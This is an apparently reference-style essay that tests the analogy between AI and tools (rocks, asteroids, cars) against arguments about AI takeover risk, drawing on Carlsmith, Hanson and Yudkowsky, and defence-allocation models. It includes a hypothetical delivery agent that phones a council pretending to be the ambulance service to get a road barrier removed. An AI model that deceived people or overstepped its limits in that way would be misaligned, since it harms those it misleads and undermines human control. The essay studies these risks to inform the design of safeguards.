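# Cognitive and physical abilities as grounds for AI risk: the comparison with tools

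## The claim about general reasoning and how to test a comparison with a tool

Arguments about the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a comparison with older machines. Machines surpassed people in strength and speed long ago. A bulldozer moves more earth than a team of labourers, an airliner travels faster than any sprinter, and a pocket calculator does long division faster than an accountant, but people still decide how to use these machines. One side finds this record reassuring and argues that a machine that reasons better than people would be another tool, and people know how to live with tools. The other side replies that people control tools by reasoning, so a machine that reasons better than they do has no real precedent.

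Both sides use everyday words loosely, and defining them resolves part of the disagreement. A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, and *risk* is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. An unfenced quarry is always a hazard, but the risk depends on who walks near it and how much light there is. *Physical ability* is what an object can do with its body or energy, through strength, speed, hardness or endurance. *Cognitive ability* is the ability to take in information and use it to predict, plan or choose. *General reasoning* is cognitive ability that applies to many kinds of problem, including new ones, without redesign. A *narrow system* performs one or a few tasks, however well, and cannot apply its skill to others.

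A *tool* is something that a person directs and that pursues no goals of its own. An *agent* is a system that chooses a series of actions towards a goal. According to Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), this requires making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The same program can be either a tool or an agent, depending on how it is used. A program that suggests a share purchase to a broker is a tool, but it becomes an agent once somebody connects it to the trading account and leaves it to buy and sell for a month.

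The last term is *superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for a system that greatly exceeds people in almost all cognitive tasks. As Wilks (2019) observes, very fast arithmetical calculators have existed for decades, so a system must have broad abilities, as well as speed, to qualify.

### The two arguments

The case for a difference in kind comes in many versions. Its common core, as premises, runs like this:

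1. General reasoning serves almost any end, while strength and speed serve only the ends that call for strength or speed.
2. An agent with enough general reasoning can supply itself with strength and speed by inventing machines, or by using machines that already exist. More muscle does not produce better plans.
3. When something blocks an agent that reasons, the agent can look for a way round, even if people put the obstacle there on purpose.
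4. People control the world mainly because they reason better than anything else in it.
5. So a machine that exceeds people in general reasoning puts human control at stake.

Carlsmith bases much of this argument on human history. No other species has built anything like Tokyo or the Large Hadron Collider, and the difference seems to come from a cluster of cognitive abilities (planning, learning, communicating, experimenting) used within an inherited culture and technology. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates the second premise more briefly. He compares a gun with a lion's paws to show that a human brain, which weighs almost nothing compared with a whole species of large animals, can find solutions that evolution never gave them.

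The argument has a gap, because a machine could reason better than anyone alive and still do only what people ask of it, which might even increase their control. The conclusion also requires that such a machine act as an agent and pursue ends that conflict with human ones. Carlsmith makes this premise explicit and treats it as one of several steps that could fail. In April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Both estimates are alarming for a catastrophe of that size, but they also imply that he thought the argument more likely than not to fail at some step.

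The case against is shorter:

1. Machines have exceeded people in one ability after another, from lifting and running to arithmetic and chess.
2. None of those machines took control of the world.
3. Intelligence is one more ability of the same sort.
4. So a machine that exceeds people in intelligence will not take control either.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises, so the argument depends on the third, which people accept for different reasons. Some doubt that general ability exists, as opposed to a large collection of separate skills. Others think it exists but expect people to direct it, as a driver directs an engine. Still others think reasoning gives less control over the world than clever people tend to believe. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and adding more machines to the list in the first premise supports none of them. If every past machine stayed under control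 because it could do only one thing, more examples of such machines would be no evidence about whether people could control a machine that can do many things.

Writers also bring up tools for different purposes, and it is easy to credit them with conclusions they never drew. Jaron Lanier said that a car goes faster than a runner, but nobody calls it a better runner. *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane* (Landymore) reports the remark from an interview in The Guardian, which *Will AI make us crazy?* (Stover, 2023) dates to March 2023. Lanier was disputing the idea that machines surpass people at all. He did not say that AI was safe, and in the same interview he described a way it might wipe out humanity. Bostrom, in a 2014 passage that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes, names bats, calculators and chess programs to distinguish superiority at one task from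 general superiority, which he thinks raises deeper problems. Yudkowsky's 2008 examples of an asteroid and a tiger concern whether a danger reacts to the people who face it.

AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that people have built skyscrapers, bulldozers and aeroplanes that are larger, stronger and faster than themselves. It infers that people can probably also build machines better than themselves at general problem-solving. Here the bulldozer supports the worry about AI because it is evidence that machines can surpass people, though it leaves open what happens afterwards. When an argument about AI mentions a bulldozer, it therefore helps to check first what conclusion the writer wants to draw from it.

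### How to judge an argument by analogy

The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an analogy as a match between systems of relations, in which the related things need not look alike. Someone arguing by analogy starts with a familiar case, the source, that is like a less familiar one, the target, in certain known respects. They then infer that a further feature of the source is probably also a feature of the target. In the argument against a difference in kind, the source is the history of machines, the target is a machine that reasons better than people, and the further feature is staying under human control.

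An argument by analogy cannot be judged by counting similarities and subtracting differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why with an example from Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments: each item bears the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it links a first item to a second and the second to a third, it links the first to the third. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

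Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a better method in 1966. She listed the features of the source and the target in two columns, with matching features side by side. Hesse required observable similarities across the rows and causal connections down the columns, so that the shared features help cause the feature that the argument carries over to the target. She also ruled out any analogy in which the target lacks something essential to how the source works. For example, physicists had modelled heat as a flowing fluid, but on Hesse's account that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

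Hesse's conditions were too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electrical fluid of the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would also attract lightning. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this attraction, but the argument was still a good reason to run the experiment. Paul Bartha's 2010 model keeps what was right in Hesse's account and loosens the rest. Bartha requires a clear causal, statistical or mathematical connection, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the feature being inferred. He then asks whether the same connection could hold in the new case, and above all whether any known difference breaks it. The test therefore has three steps: list the shared features, ask whether they are connected to the conclusion in the familiar case, and look for a difference that breaks the connection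 in the new one.

The table uses this method to test whether the conclusion that people stay in control carries over from a bulldozer to a machine that exceeds people in general reasoning.

| Feature | Bulldozer | Machine that out-reasons people | Does it help to explain why people control the bulldozer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People built it | Yes | Yes | A little: the builders fitted the levers and the brake |
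| It exceeds people at something | Yes | Yes | No |
| A person chooses each movement | Yes | Only while people use it as a tool | Yes |
| It does one kind of work | Yes | No | Yes |
| It makes no plans to get round a barrier | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |

The two machines clearly agree in the first two rows of the table, but those rows explain very little. Exceeding people at something may even count against the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel case, an argument that infers simple life on Mars from microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes. Both places are cold, which looks like support for the argument, but cold hinders life. Similarly, a bulldozer's strength doesn't help people stop it, and makes it more important that they can. The features that keep a bulldozer under control are lower in the table, where the resemblance is either absent or depends on how people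 build and use the machine.

The same test also weakens a common analogy used to argue that AI is dangerous. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people control their fate because people are more intelligent, and AI could put humanity in the chimpanzees' position. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence does not reliably bring control. He adds that the conclusion may not follow because people can steer much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans. He acknowledges that whether people will steer it well enough is a separate question.

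One relevant difference weakens an analogy more than any number of irrelevant ones. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects several examples, including the quip that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The paper quotes a reply that nobody is about to move billions of people to Mars, while large scientific and technical resources already go into making AI more capable. This is a good reply, since the lack of any such effort is what makes the Mars worry idle. The reply then compares AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe, drink or eat. That analogy deserves the same scrutiny, because it assumes that AI developers have made no provision for safety.

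How strong an analogy must be also depends on the conclusion drawn from it. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and he concluded only that it was not unreasonable to think they might be inhabited. An analogy can fairly easily support a conclusion like that, or like "this idea deserves investigation". People who design safeguards need something close to "this machine will stay under control", which requires a much stronger analogy.

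No formula replaces this kind of examination. John Norton, another philosopher of science, argues that each good analogy depends on particular facts about the two things compared, and that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones. Bartha (2020), who has worked more than most on general criteria, agrees that there is no universal formal scheme. Whether the tool comparison holds therefore depends on facts about machines, and logic can only help us identify which facts to look for.

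### Hanson and Yudkowsky on analogy

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether analogies of any sort should guide forecasts about AI. The debate arose from a larger dispute over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

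Yudkowsky had set out his view of analogy in June, in a post called *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*. He criticized designers who expected a neural network to think because it was parallel and interconnected like a brain. He wrote that a computer chip adds because its maker understood addition and arranged the transistors accordingly, and that it would add just as well if nobody had ever seen an abacus. In his view, we should ask how something works inside. Hanson objected in the comments that looking for similarities is one of the best ways to find that out, and that one person may see only a superficial resemblance where another, with the right concepts, sees causal structure. Another reader worried that reasoning from one's own model of how a thing works inside invites bias, so people who do it usually do worse than people who check how similar cases went.

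A later commenter wrote that the post had aged poorly, which is a fair criticism of its example. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and they resemble a brain far less closely than Yudkowsky thought they would have to before anyone could expect them to think. But his logical point still holds that a bad analogy gives its conclusion no support, even though the conclusion may be true. In the argument over tools, showing that AI is unlike a bulldozer removes a reason for calm but does not by itself give a reason for alarm.

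In November Hanson offered a historical test. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart had proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and repeating the process with each new set. His group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had scattered. Hanson asked why, if that head start did not let a small group overtake everyone else, we should expect a small group of AI minds to do so. He and Yudkowsky could not agree on whether the case was relevant, and Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting".

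He based this on a distinction between three situations. If the parts of a problem behave precisely, as with a moon rocket, one can calculate a result that nobody has seen before. If the problem resembles many earlier ones, it is safer to assume that it will turn out as they did. If the underlying causes have changed, past cases mislead, and one can only think through the new causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. Engineers thinking at human speed produced that trend, so nobody should extrapolate it past the point where much faster minds do the engineering.

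Hanson's reply, *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, rejects the choice between surface and depth. It argues that two things are similar or not with respect to a purpose, because different features matter for different purposes. The energy a hammer delivers depends on its length, the mass of its head and its recoil. Its length and conductivity matter when deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, and its texture and colour matter when judging it as a wall decoration. For the growth of machine intelligence, Hanson preferred the concepts economists use for innovation, under which the arrival of humans, farming and industry look relevantly similar. Yudkowsky answered the next day that to put self-improving AI in one group with farming and industry "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". In his view, the real argument lay in the reasons for drawing the boundary there. Hanson said that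 thousands of researchers had tested his concepts over decades.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on method than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson's hammer example illustrates the same point as Bartha's model, that the features that matter depend on the conclusion. When Yudkowsky demanded to know where a grouping comes from, he was asking for the connection within the source. They disagreed about whether, in a new case, to trust concepts with a long record in other fields or a new causal account with no record. Neither choice did especially well. Both thought the feasible routes to machine intelligence included direct hand-coding and the emulation of human brains, and they argued about which would come first, but the field turned instead to large networks trained on data. That is some reason to treat both kinds of forecast with care, and to prefer questions that people can answer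 by testing an actual machine.

### Five questions

The five questions below are this reference's own procedure, and none of the writers above uses them as a set. They apply Bartha's last two steps to tools. Each question names a feature that might explain why people have kept control of a machine, or why they might lose it. One asks each question about both the older tool and the AI system.

1. *Range: how many ends does the ability serve?* A pile driver's force is good for driving piles. If an ability serves many ends, a list of the ways in which it could do harm will be long and probably incomplete.
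2. *Response: does the thing react to precautions?* A fence has the same effect on a rolling boulder however often the boulder meets it. Some hazards change course when people defend themselves.
3. *Power: does more of the ability give more control over the world?* Strength beyond a certain point is of little use to anyone, and it is an open question how far this holds for reasoning as well.
4. *Self-improvement: can the ability serve to increase itself?* A faster car does not help anyone to design a faster car, at least not much. Engelbart hoped that better software would help to write better software.
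5. *Purpose: who sets the end?* With a tool the answer is always a person. With an agent a person may set the end, or may have meant to set it and failed.

An answer matters only if it bears on the reason for the conclusion, so the answers can't be added up into a score. Somebody who argues that AI will be safe because people will always choose its goals is making a claim about purpose, and evidence about range does not refute it. Somebody who argues that chess programs never hurt anyone is probably relying on range without saying so, since a program that can only play chess has few opportunities to hurt anyone. The questions also separate existing AI systems from imagined ones, since a comparison with a tool can be sound for an existing system but worthless for an imagined one.

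### A test for "different in kind"

Any two things differ in some way, so the claim that general reasoning is "different in kind" needs a test. By one workable test, two hazards differ in kind when the safeguards that suit one fail for the other, and only in degree when stronger versions of the same safeguards would work. A higher wall can hold back a higher river, but it may not stop a burglar, who can go to the back door or persuade someone to let him in. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction between a nuclear accident and the loss of control over agents that seek power. Contamination is hard to contain and clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas the agents he describes would try to defeat the people containing them.

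A difference in kind, in this sense, is not necessarily a difference in seriousness. Most riverside towns have more to fear from floods than from burglars. A difference in kind also does not mean that people are helpless. They have long used locks, witnesses and courts against burglars, though these would be useless against a river. If AI does not resemble a tool in the relevant way, the test shows only that the safety record of tools is not evidence about AI and that people need safeguards of a different design.

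A general-purpose AI agent resembles a car's route planner in how it responds to obstacles and in having its purpose set by a person, but it has a wider range of actions. For example, a courier firm might tell an agent to get a parcel across town by noon, and the council might then put a barrier across the main road. Both the agent and a route planner would find another way. The route planner can only choose other streets on its map, and the council, which has the same map, can close those with more barriers. The agent might take another street, but it might also hire a cyclist, or phone the council pretending to be the ambulance service and ask for the barrier to be removed. More barriers would not prevent that, so the two need different safeguards, even though the agent in this example pursues only the delivery its owner asked for.

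## Rocks and other hazards that do not respond to precautions

A rock is one of the simplest hazards, so it makes a good first case for the five questions. A block of granite can kill someone because of where it sits and how far it can fall. Granite is also much harder than bone and lasts far longer than any person, but nobody fears it for those reasons. Anyone who calls a machine a threat because it surpasses people in some attribute must therefore explain how that attribute leads to harm.

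It is fair to demand this of the argument about general reasoning, whose premises about range and getting around obstacles are meant to meet the demand. Granite is not evidence against those premises, because the answer to all five questions is close to "no" for granite. Its hardness serves few ends, and only when a person uses it. A block of granite does the same thing whether or not there is a fence. More hardness would not give it control over anything or help make it harder still, and it has no purpose until somebody uses it for one.

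An asteroid is also a rock, and a large one could kill everybody. According to Arc Digital's *Awaiting the Asteroid*, the danger to the human species begins with asteroids in the kilometre range. The one that may have killed the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide. A rock half as wide would carry about 10²³ joules, which is more than a century of the world's present energy use. Much smaller asteroids could still destroy a city. In Space.com's *Asteroid apocalypse*, a researcher named Collins says that an asteroid the size of Dimorphos would, if it fell on London, leave a crater over a mile wide, kill everyone in the centre and break windows across the south east of England. Collins adds that a hit on any densely populated area is extremely unlikely.

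Catastrophe therefore doesn't require intelligence, so a machine that is "not really intelligent" could still be dangerous. Yudkowsky's post *Optimization* argues that if a machine's actions wiped out humanity, people would be just as dead whether or not the machine counted as intelligent. But the asteroid example doesn't show that intelligence is irrelevant to danger, just as accidental house fires don't show that arsonists are harmless.

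Asteroids also come up in arguments about technology's good record. A reply to the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib grants that technology has long been good for people, then supposes that telescopes detect a giant asteroid heading for Earth. It points out that the laws of gravity would not change to keep living standards rising. This is a sound answer to anyone who relies on the record alone, but it works because the telescopes have found a particular asteroid and its path. Nobody has plotted the course of AI in that way, and the two sides disagree about whether comparable evidence of a coming disaster exists.

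### Asteroids, tigers and devils

Yudkowsky's asteroid and tiger come from *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a post of 28 October 2008 that Keenan (2008) reproduces at length in *How difficult is Artificial Intelligence?*. With enough warning, people could deflect an asteroid with a nuclear weapon or a can of black paint. Paint would change how the surface absorbs and gives off the sun's heat, producing a tiny push that adds up over many years. The asteroid will not intercept the weapon or paint its other side to cancel the effect, and the asteroid belt will not send a replacement. NASA tried a version of this in September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos and shortened that asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

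A tiger is harder to deal with than a rock. It follows a person who runs or dodges, and it waits under the tree if the person climbs one. But it cannot counter an armoured tank or poisoned meat, because tigers did not evolve to handle either. People can therefore beat both hazards, though the obvious precautions fail against the tiger and they have to find one it cannot counter. The worry is that a machine with general reasoning would have few such weaknesses, or none that people could find in time.

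Another reader objected that people have gaps too, since confirmation bias and a poor feel for statistics make them easy to bait. The reader suggested that opaque mortgage-backed securities, then at the centre of a financial crisis, were the human equivalent of poisoned meat. Yudkowsky replied that selling someone a bad financial product is more like trying to outrun the tiger or punch it on the nose. People understand that kind of contest, and the victim can fight back "if it thinks of doing so".

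The reply is right that a buyer can read the contract or hire someone to read it, while a tiger cannot have the meat analysed. But "if it thinks of doing so" is a large concession, since many of the buyers did not think of it and lost their money. Like those buyers, a machine may fail to notice a trap that it is able to recognise.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had made a similar distinction in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He described two devils. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who will bluff and change tactics to win. The Augustinian devil is the disorder and difficulty of nature, which may take all our resources to understand but does not try to deceive us. Once a physicist has worked out how a material behaves, it won't change its behavior to thwart him. Wiener concluded that a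 researcher depends on his best moments because he can recover from mistakes, while a chess player depends on his worst because his opponent is waiting for a mistake. He also thought that the habit of studying nature made scientists easy to dupe in war and politics.

### Defending against chance and against an opponent

Wiener's contrast has a practical counterpart in spending on defence. *Probabilistic risk* comes from something that strikes by chance, regardless of defences, while *strategic risk* comes from something that takes defences into account when choosing what to do. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites, assuming that each unit of money buys a fixed reduction in damage. The defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good if the risk is probabilistic,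 but spread it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable site or sites if the risk is strategic. Neither rule matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

A small example shows how much the two rules can differ. Suppose a strike will hit exactly one of two sites, and would cause a loss of 100 at site A or 60 at site B. The defender has a budget of 40, and each unit spent at a site reduces the loss there by one. A chance strike hits A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. An opponent sees the defences and strikes whichever site will lose more.

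| Spending | Loss if A is hit | Loss if B is hit | Expected loss against chance | Loss against an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 | 64 | 100 |
| 40 on B | 100 | 20 | 28 | 100 |
| 25 on A, 15 on B (in proportion to the losses) | 75 | 45 | 48 | 75 |
| 40 on A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If chance decides where the strike falls, a unit spent on B saves 0.9 on average and a unit spent on A saves 0.1, so all the money should go to B. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. An opponent would respond to that plan by hitting A, and the loss would be 100, the same as with no defences. If the defender puts everything on A instead, the loss is 60 wherever the opponent strikes. With a budget of 60, the defender would split the money, spending 50 on A and 10 on B to leave 50 at risk in each place.

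A defender who doesn't know whether the threat will be chance or an opponent has to weigh two possible errors. Preparing for chance and facing an opponent leads to a loss of 100, when the other plan would have limited it to 60. Preparing for an opponent and facing chance leads to a loss of 60, when the other plan would have limited it to 28. In this example, the two plans have equal expected losses when the probability of an opponent is 4/9, or about 44%. Even a fairly small chance that the threat is a saboteur rather than a storm is therefore worth considering, but it doesn't settle the choice by itself.

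An opponent can also adjust its effort. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, model an attacker who chooses a level of effort after seeing the defences. Better defences can lead the attacker to try harder, to make up for the lower chance of success, or to try less hard, because attacking is no longer worthwhile. In the first case some of the defender's money is wasted, and in the second it does more good than its direct effect on the target. The sea does not respond to a sea wall in this way. Zhuang and Bier offer the model for qualitative insight and do not expect it to guide specific decisions, because its inputs are hard to estimate.

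### When the threat does its own research

The opponent in the two-site example knows only what the defender knows. A real opponent may find out more, and *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that this undermines the usual way of calculating risk. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear reactors. Applied to terrorism, it multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the damage a successful attack would do. Some analysts held that these probabilities work the same way for terrorists as for natural hazards.

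Brown and Cox first show that publishing an estimate can make it false. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and that the attacker reads the ranking. He avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look too hard, and carries out the one in the middle. The attacks that the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. A different attacker might carry out whichever attack is ranked first. The experts would then be right every time, even if they ranked the attacks at random.

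Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem. In another example, an attacker must choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for each. On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should defend only against B, which saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000).

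Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. If it will, which has a 60% chance, he uses B. If not, he switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defences now saves 576,000, of which 480,000 come from the cases where he uses B and 96,000 from those where he switches to A. The defender's probabilities were correct given what the defender knew, but the defender wrongly assumed that the attacker would act on the same information.

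Past data can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox imagine a record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, even though both elite and ordinary attackers did better with type B. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 10 of their 11 type B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. The totals make A look like the weak point because elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens its defences against A and so drives both groups towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

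These numbers are invented, so they prove that the method can fail but not how often. Brown and Cox also cite research in which experts predicted what political leaders and combatants would do, and the predictions were slightly less useful than random guesses. They recommend choosing defences that remain effective whatever an attacker might know, and building power grids and other systems that keep working after damage.

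A defender can also deter a threat that reasons, which is impossible with an earthquake. If the attacker in the two-plan example can research both plans, there is a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) that he will find that neither would work and stay at home. Honest publicity about good defences can therefore prevent an attack.

### Searching without hostility

These models assume an attacker who wants to do harm. Golany and colleagues define strategic uncertainty as uncertainty caused by "an adverse interested party". Few warnings about AI depend on the AI being malicious, and whether AI systems have aims opposed to their users' is a separate factual question. The mathematics therefore cannot be applied to AI without changes.

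A process can respond to precautions without any hostility. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic without planning to, because the drug kills the vulnerable ones and any that resist it multiply. Engineers have used the same trial and selection to design electronic circuits. *Surprising examples of non-human optimization*, a forum post, cites an attempt to evolve a frequency discriminator (a circuit that tells one tone from another), which produced a very unorthodox design. The search kept whatever worked, whether or not a person would have thought of it, and nobody was opposing the engineers.

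Predicting what a search process will do is different from predicting where an asteroid or a billiard ball will end up, which requires following its path. *Optimization* points out that it is much easier to predict that the chess computer Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves. Someone guarding against a search process may likewise know what outcome it will reach but have little idea how it will get there, which makes it hard to decide which precautions to take.

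The two-site example shows how much of the strategic rule applies. Suppose a farmer has seed worth 100 in barn A and feed worth 60 in barn B. Each winter, rats get into one barn and ruin what they can reach. They choose the barn with the most gaps in its walls, which is B in nine winters out of ten. If the farmer spends 40 on lidded bins in B, the bins protect feed worth 40, and the rats still come to B as often as before. The expected loss is 28, the same as against chance, at least until the rats learn that A has better food. If the farmer instead spends the 40 on sheet metal, it closes all the gaps in one barn. Putting the metal on B sends the rats to A, where the farmer loses 100, while putting it on A leaves them in B, where the loss is 60. These losses are the same as against a strategic opponent, even though the rats don't intend to harm the farmer.

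If a precaution only limits the damage, the rule for chance still works, with the system's preferences setting the odds, but if it blocks the system from what it is looking for, the defender has to ask where the system will go next. Even then, the rats differ from an enemy. With no defences, an enemy would go to A every winter because the seed is worth more, while the rats would mostly go to B. A heap of spoiled grain by the hedge might also keep the rats out of both barns, but it would not interest a saboteur. Similarly, the delivery agent that pretended to be the ambulance service might have left the council alone if someone had given it an honest way to get the parcel across town.

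Predicting where a system will go next requires estimating what it wants and believes. Rios and Rios Insua propose a method for this in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. They criticise standard game theory for assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which is unrealistic when both sides are trying to conceal them. Their defender assigns probabilities to the aims and beliefs the attacker might have, works out the attacker's best choice for each combination, and uses the results to calculate the probability of each attack. In their example, officials deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights consider two classes of hijacker, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The method assumes that the other side does what best serves its own aims. Those aims need not be directly opposed to the defender's, so in principle the method would suit the rats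 as well as the hijackers. But its answers are only as good as the guesses about aims, and for a new kind of machine there would be little evidence to support those guesses.

### How people misuse the comparison

It is a misuse of the rock comparison to argue that more intelligent machines won't take over the world because granite is harder than people and never has. By the same reasoning, a village would have nothing to fear from an invading army, since the army, like granite, only surpasses people in some respect.

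Deflecting one asteroid doesn't make another more likely to hit, so the risk estimates for the others can stay the same. But if an AI system looks for ways around obstacles, blocking one route may lead it to use others more, so the estimates need revising each time someone adds a safeguard. Planners who treat such a system like an asteroid can make the mistake of adding a safeguard against the most likely accident and keeping their old estimates for every other kind.

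People who reject the rock comparison can make the opposite mistake of treating any machine that gets round a barrier as an enemy. They then defend whatever would be worst to lose, which in the two-site example means accepting an expected loss of 60 when 28 was possible. They may also never think of putting out the spoiled grain.

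## Cars and other strong, fast machines under a driver

A moving car can kill someone, as a falling rock can, but a person decides where the car goes. Writers who expect AI to remain a tool therefore like to compare AI to cars. The best known of them is Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft who helped invent virtual reality.

### Lanier's argument

Lanier's remark that a faster car is not a better runner rests on his view that AI consists of human abilities. A language model such as GPT-4 draws on text that people wrote, so its output is a new arrangement of many people's work. Lanier thinks asking whether that arrangement beats a person is as confused as asking whether a car has won a race against a runner.

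He gave a fuller version in April 2023 in The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I.*, which describes GPT-4 as something like a larger Wikipedia mixed together by statistics. Lanier calls such programs a form of social collaboration and says the most pragmatic position is to think of AI as "a tool, not a creature". He argues that seeing a mind in the machine makes people worse engineers, though he does not claim to have proved that his colleagues who see one are wrong. If a chatbot becomes menacing, someone who looks for the people behind the data may find the soap opera that the program was imitating and can then adjust the inputs, while someone who believes in a new mind has little to work with.

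Lanier has kept to this view since. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a Beauty at Work podcast released at the end of 2025, he compared a large model to an M. C. Escher picture in which the viewer can see either of two figures equally well. One can treat the model as a thing by itself or, following Wiener, as a web of connections that includes people. He also called it a "great fallacy" to believe that computers can become arbitrarily smart, because the belief assumes that people will not change or create anything in the meantime. His May 2026 interview with the Foresight Institute, *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, includes a safety proposal inspired by multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reports him saying on another podcast that anyone who opens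 the "black box" of a model finds only people inside. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* makes a similar scholarly case, grouping the models with writing, print and Internet search as ways of using what other people have learned.

The source of an ability does not limit how far it can go. Every part of a car also comes from human skill, and that does not make the car slower. Some AI systems also learn mainly from their own trials. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. It started with little more than a description of the game, so its skill was hardly a mixture of other people's games. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention AlphaZero in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a normal technology like electricity. Like Lanier, they regard AI as a tool, but they do not need his premise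 to do so.

Lanier's account of what AI is does not settle how much harm AI could do. In a May 2023 interview with UnHerd, he repeated his warning about extinction and said "I'm not anti-doomist". Yet Semafor's announcement of a television interview with him, *Artificial intelligence is not a threat to humans* (2023), gives his view as "Humanity has nothing to fear". That conclusion does not follow from the remark about the runner, since a car that hits a runner does the same damage whether or not anyone calls the car a better runner.

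Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, draws a reassuring conclusion from the comparison. In his 2021 article, Mind Matters' *Chicken Little AI Dystopians*, he writes that AI "is and will remain a tool" and that a car, or even a bicycle, goes a lot faster than he can run. He expects safeguards to make AI acceptably safe, as circuit breakers did for household electricity. But the bicycle adds little to his argument, which depends on the claim that computers only follow algorithms and that understanding, sentience and creativity are not algorithmic. Even if that is true, a program without understanding could still carry out a long series of harmful steps. The circuit breaker example also favours his case, because electricity doesn't change its behaviour when someone fits a breaker.

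### What limits the harm a car can do

William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the US federal road safety agency in the 1960s, gave the standard account of how cars injure people. He treated energy as the cause of injury, just as a microbe is the cause of an infection. Tissue is damaged when energy reaches it in a larger amount or at a faster rate than it can absorb. This also explains burns, falls and electric shocks, and it suggested safeguards other than telling people to be careful. Haddon's 1970 paper *On the Escape of Tigers* lists ten strategies, including reducing the amount of energy, preventing its release and putting a barrier in its way. Keeping a tiger in its cage is one of his examples of preventing release.

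A car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. A 1,500 kg car has about 145 kilojoules (kJ) at 50 km/h and 579 kJ at 100 km/h. Unless its fuel catches fire, the car can deliver no more than its kinetic energy to whatever it hits.

Whether a car hits something ahead of it depends on its stopping distance, which is vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the rate of braking. If the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and the car brakes at 7 m/s², a reasonable rate on a dry road, a car at 50 km/h travels 21 m before the brakes act and 14 m afterwards, for a total of 35 m. At 100 km/h the distances are 42 m and 55 m, for a total of 97 m. If a child steps into the road 35 m ahead, the slower car just stops in time, but the faster one reaches the child before its driver has touched the brake.

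| Car at 100 km/h, with one change | Safeguard that acts on this term | Energy before braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 579 kJ | 97 m |
| Speed (v) reduced to 80 km/h | Speed limits | 370 kJ | 69 m |
| Braking (a) improved to 9 m/s² | Rules on brakes and tyres | 579 kJ | 85 m |
| Reaction time (t) lengthened to 2.5 s | Licences and drink-driving laws, which aim to prevent this | 579 kJ | 125 m |

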